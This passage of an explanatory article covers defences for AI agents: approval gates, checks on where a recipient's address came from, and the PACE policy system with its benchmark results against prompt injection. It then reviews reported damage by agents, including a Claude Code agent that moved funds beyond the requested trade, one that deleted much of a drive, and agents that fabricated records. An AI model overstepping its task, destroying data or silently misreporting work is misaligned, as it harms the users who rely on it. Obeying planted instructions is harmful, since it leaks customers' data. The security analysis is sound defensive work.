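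A reviewer as inattentive as the testers would barely change the result. The shop would do better to require approval only for the few calls that could do serious damage. If only three of the 200 calls delete something or send mail to a stranger, the reviewer gets three requests a day and has time to look at each one. Some harmful calls will still get through, so those actions also need to be reversible where possible, for example through soft delete.

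### Checking where a value came from

A policy check applies a written rule to every call, so it doesn't get tired. A useful rule for a mail tool concerns the provenance of the recipient's address, meaning where the agent got it. For the shop, it could be as short as this:

```python
def permitted(call, user_message):
    if call.name == "send_email":
        return call.args["to"] in addresses_in(user_message)
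    return call.name in READING_TOOLS
```

A check can restrict the agent to sending mail only to addresses that the user typed. If a planted review contains an instruction to send a customer's details to a stranger, the check rejects the resulting call. But it also blocks the reply when the user asks, "Reply to the supplier who wrote this morning", because the address is in the supplier's email and not in the request. The check doesn't examine the message's contents, so the agent could still send the wrong customer's details to the right address.

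PACE is a more ambitious version of this idea. Li and colleagues describe how it handles a tool call:

1. PACE turns the user's request into a set of permissions, which specify the allowed operations, resources and values, with a budget and an expiry time. Nothing the model writes can add to them.
2. When the model requests a call, PACE freezes the parameters and compares them with values it has already recorded. It treats anything from a web page, a tool's result, the agent's memory or an installed skill as untrusted. It separately marks passwords, personal data and other protected information.
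3. PACE looks for a path from an untrusted or protected value to an unsafe effect, such as sending mail. If it finds one, it proposes the cheapest way to cut the path, which is nearly always to block the call.
4. It also runs nine checks on the call's effects. They include whether the user's request authorises them, whether they would reveal confidential data and whether they fit the budget.

Six rules, applied in order, turn these findings into a decision:

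| Rule | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The tool or one of its parameters has no definition | Refuse |
| R2 | Every effect is reversible, sends nothing out and leaves nothing lasting behind | Allow |
| R3 | The call has outside authorisation, no protected data influences it, and it passes all nine checks | Allow |
| R4 | Any effect fails the checks | Refuse |
| R5 | PACE has no workable way to cut an unsafe path | Refuse |
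| R6 | PACE has changed the call, and the new version fails the checks | Refuse |

If no rule settles the matter, PACE makes the proposed cut, or runs the call as it is when there is nothing to cut.

Suppose a user writes, "Email the March invoice to ana@example.com". The agent reads the invoice with a tool, so the text of the email comes from an untrusted source, and step 3 marks the call for blocking. But the user asked for this email to go to this address, so the call can pass the checks in step 4, and PACE then restores the call. An email to an address taken from a planted review would fail those checks.

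Restoring blocked calls makes PACE usable but weakens its formal guarantee. Li and colleagues prove their main results for a stricter version without R2, R3 or restored calls. All their experiments used the looser version, which can also apply some prepared repairs to a call without rechecking the result.

#### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Li and colleagues ran PACE on eight existing benchmarks with three models. They wrote the policies and tool definitions for each benchmark in advance and froze them before the final runs. The results for GPT-5.6 Luna on four of the benchmarks show the general pattern. The attack figures are for whichever type of attack worked best in each condition:

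| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded: no defence | With PACE | Tasks completed: no defence | With PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 100% | 8.1% | 73.8% | 72.1% |
| AgentDyn | 19.5% | 0% | 74.8% | 73.6% |
| ASB | 81.1% | 8.8% | 80.3% | 81.6% |
| PASB | 97.5% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |

Across all models and types of attack, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons with other defences, tied for the lowest in 14 and did worse in 3. Li and colleagues adapted many of the rival defences to these benchmarks themselves, so PACE's comparison with no defence is more reliable than its ranking against them.

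On the full benchmarks, PACE never cost more than three percentage points of completed tasks. A separate experiment was less encouraging. To find out which part of PACE did the work, the researchers switched its parts on and off in 1,167 cases with the model Qwen-3.8-27B:

| Parts switched on | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
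|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Path check only (step 3) | 0% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Permissions and effect checks only (steps 1 and 4) | 0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Complete PACE | 0% | 67.2% | 0% | 33.3% |

On these AgentDyn cases, PACE halved the number of completed tasks. The subset includes only 60 AgentDyn cases, and Li and colleagues note that its mix of tasks differs from that of the full benchmarks. Even so, a company shouldn't assume a loss of only three points without trying PACE on its own work.

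Used alone, the path check stopped every attack on both benchmarks but made the agent nearly useless. Almost everything a helpful agent does depends on something it has read, so a rule against acting on untrusted text blocks most of its work. In AgentDyn, PACE found a path to cut in 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls. Comparing each call's effects with the user's request stopped nearly as many attacks and let the agent complete more tasks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown a security benefit unique to the full combination.

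They also let an attacking model revise its planted text for up to 50 attempts per case. It succeeded in 21 of 30 cases without a defence and in none with PACE, though with only 30 cases the true success rate with PACE could be as high as about 11%. All 30 cases had goals outside what the user had authorised. When the researchers checked every pairing of user task and attack in AgentDojo, about 40% of the attacks had goals that passed the authorisation check. If a user asks an agent to pay bills, for example, a planted instruction to make another payment may be hard to distinguish from the user's request, and only the other checks could stop it.

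#### Who writes the policy

A drawback of policy checks is that someone has to write the policies. Rules that are too loose let attacks through, and people may get annoyed with overly strict rules and switch them off. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna completed only 11.3% of AgentDyn's tasks when restricted by Progent, an earlier system that uses written rules to limit tools and their parameters.

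PACE's design partly answers this objection, although Li and colleagues don't address it directly. It works out the permissions for each request automatically, so nobody has to predict every task. People still have to describe every tool, including which of its effects are reversible, which send data out and what each parameter controls. The researchers did this separately for each benchmark and acknowledge that no automatic check can confirm that the descriptions are correct. If somebody labels the effects of a tool that sends mail as reversible and internal, R2 could let the mail through.

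This would take about an afternoon for the shop's nine tools, and the table of what each tool reads and sends is already a good start. It would take much longer for an office assistant with 82 tools, and the descriptions need another review whenever a supplier changes a tool. PACE can also fail to track a value if the model paraphrases or translates it, or if a tool makes further calls that its description doesn't mention. A company that can't maintain such a system can still use simple rules for its few most dangerous tools.

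### Which limits would have prevented reported damage

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), written for the security company Cyera, examines reports of damage caused by AI systems. Halamish and Tokarev gathered 7,246 public incident records from September 2023 to May 2026, using the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, safety research, the security press and developer discussions. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to remove irrelevant records and group the rest, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to businesses, including 188 in which an AI system caused direct harm without an outside attacker.

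Cyera sells data-security products, and *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (Cyera, 2026) uses the same problem to promote one of them, Agent Guardian. The collection has other weaknesses. Its numbers for the different kinds of damage add up to 218, not 188, and Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference. Some cases have little to do with an agent's choice of tool calls, such as customer records that a company left in a public database. The collection is therefore more useful as a list of things that go wrong than as a measure of how often they do.

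The table gives the limit that would probably have helped most with each kind of damage. The counts come from Cyera, but the matching of limits to damage is a judgement based on short descriptions:

| Kind of damage | Cases | Limit most likely to help | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted data or code | 65 | No deletion tool, and a login that can't delete | Files the agent overwrites |
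| Weak access control or bypassed safeguards | 59 | Permissions that the agent can't change | Actions within those permissions |
| Disrupted services | 30 | Production tools only for approved tasks | Failures in systems such as self-driving taxis |
| Silently false or corrupted data | 23 | None of the five; somebody has to check the results | — |
| Exposed data and secrets | 22 | No access to secrets, and fixed recipients | Private details in an authorised message |
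| Lost money | 19 | Maximum amounts and a spending limit | Bad decisions below the limit |

Approving calls one at a time can fail to prevent financial losses. In one case, an agent stuck in a loop made 2.3 million calls to a paid service over a weekend and ran up a $47,000 bill. Each call was probably harmless on its own, so a reviewer would have had no reason to refuse it. A limit of 10,000 calls would have prevented most of the loss.

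In another case, a user asked Claude Code to close a single cryptocurrency position. According to his report on GitHub, the agent wrote and ran code that also moved about 1,446 USDT, a currency tied to the dollar, from one of his accounts to another. An approval prompt might have helped if he had noticed the transfer in the code. An exchange key that permitted trades but not transfers would have blocked it even if he had missed it.

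The silent failures are the hardest to prevent by limiting tools. When an agent invents records and saves them in the right file, it makes the tool call its user wanted but fills the file with false data. Requiring approval for the call doesn't help unless the reviewer compares the records with their source.

An approval gate protects against deletions in a way that the low catch rates don't reflect, because the call doesn't run if nobody answers. One user reported that Claude Code deleted much of his Windows drive during a session he had left unattended for about 40 minutes. A prompt would have kept the files safe at least until he returned. But people often turn prompts off so they can leave an agent working, and then only the agent's account permissions and other automatic limits can stop a deletion.
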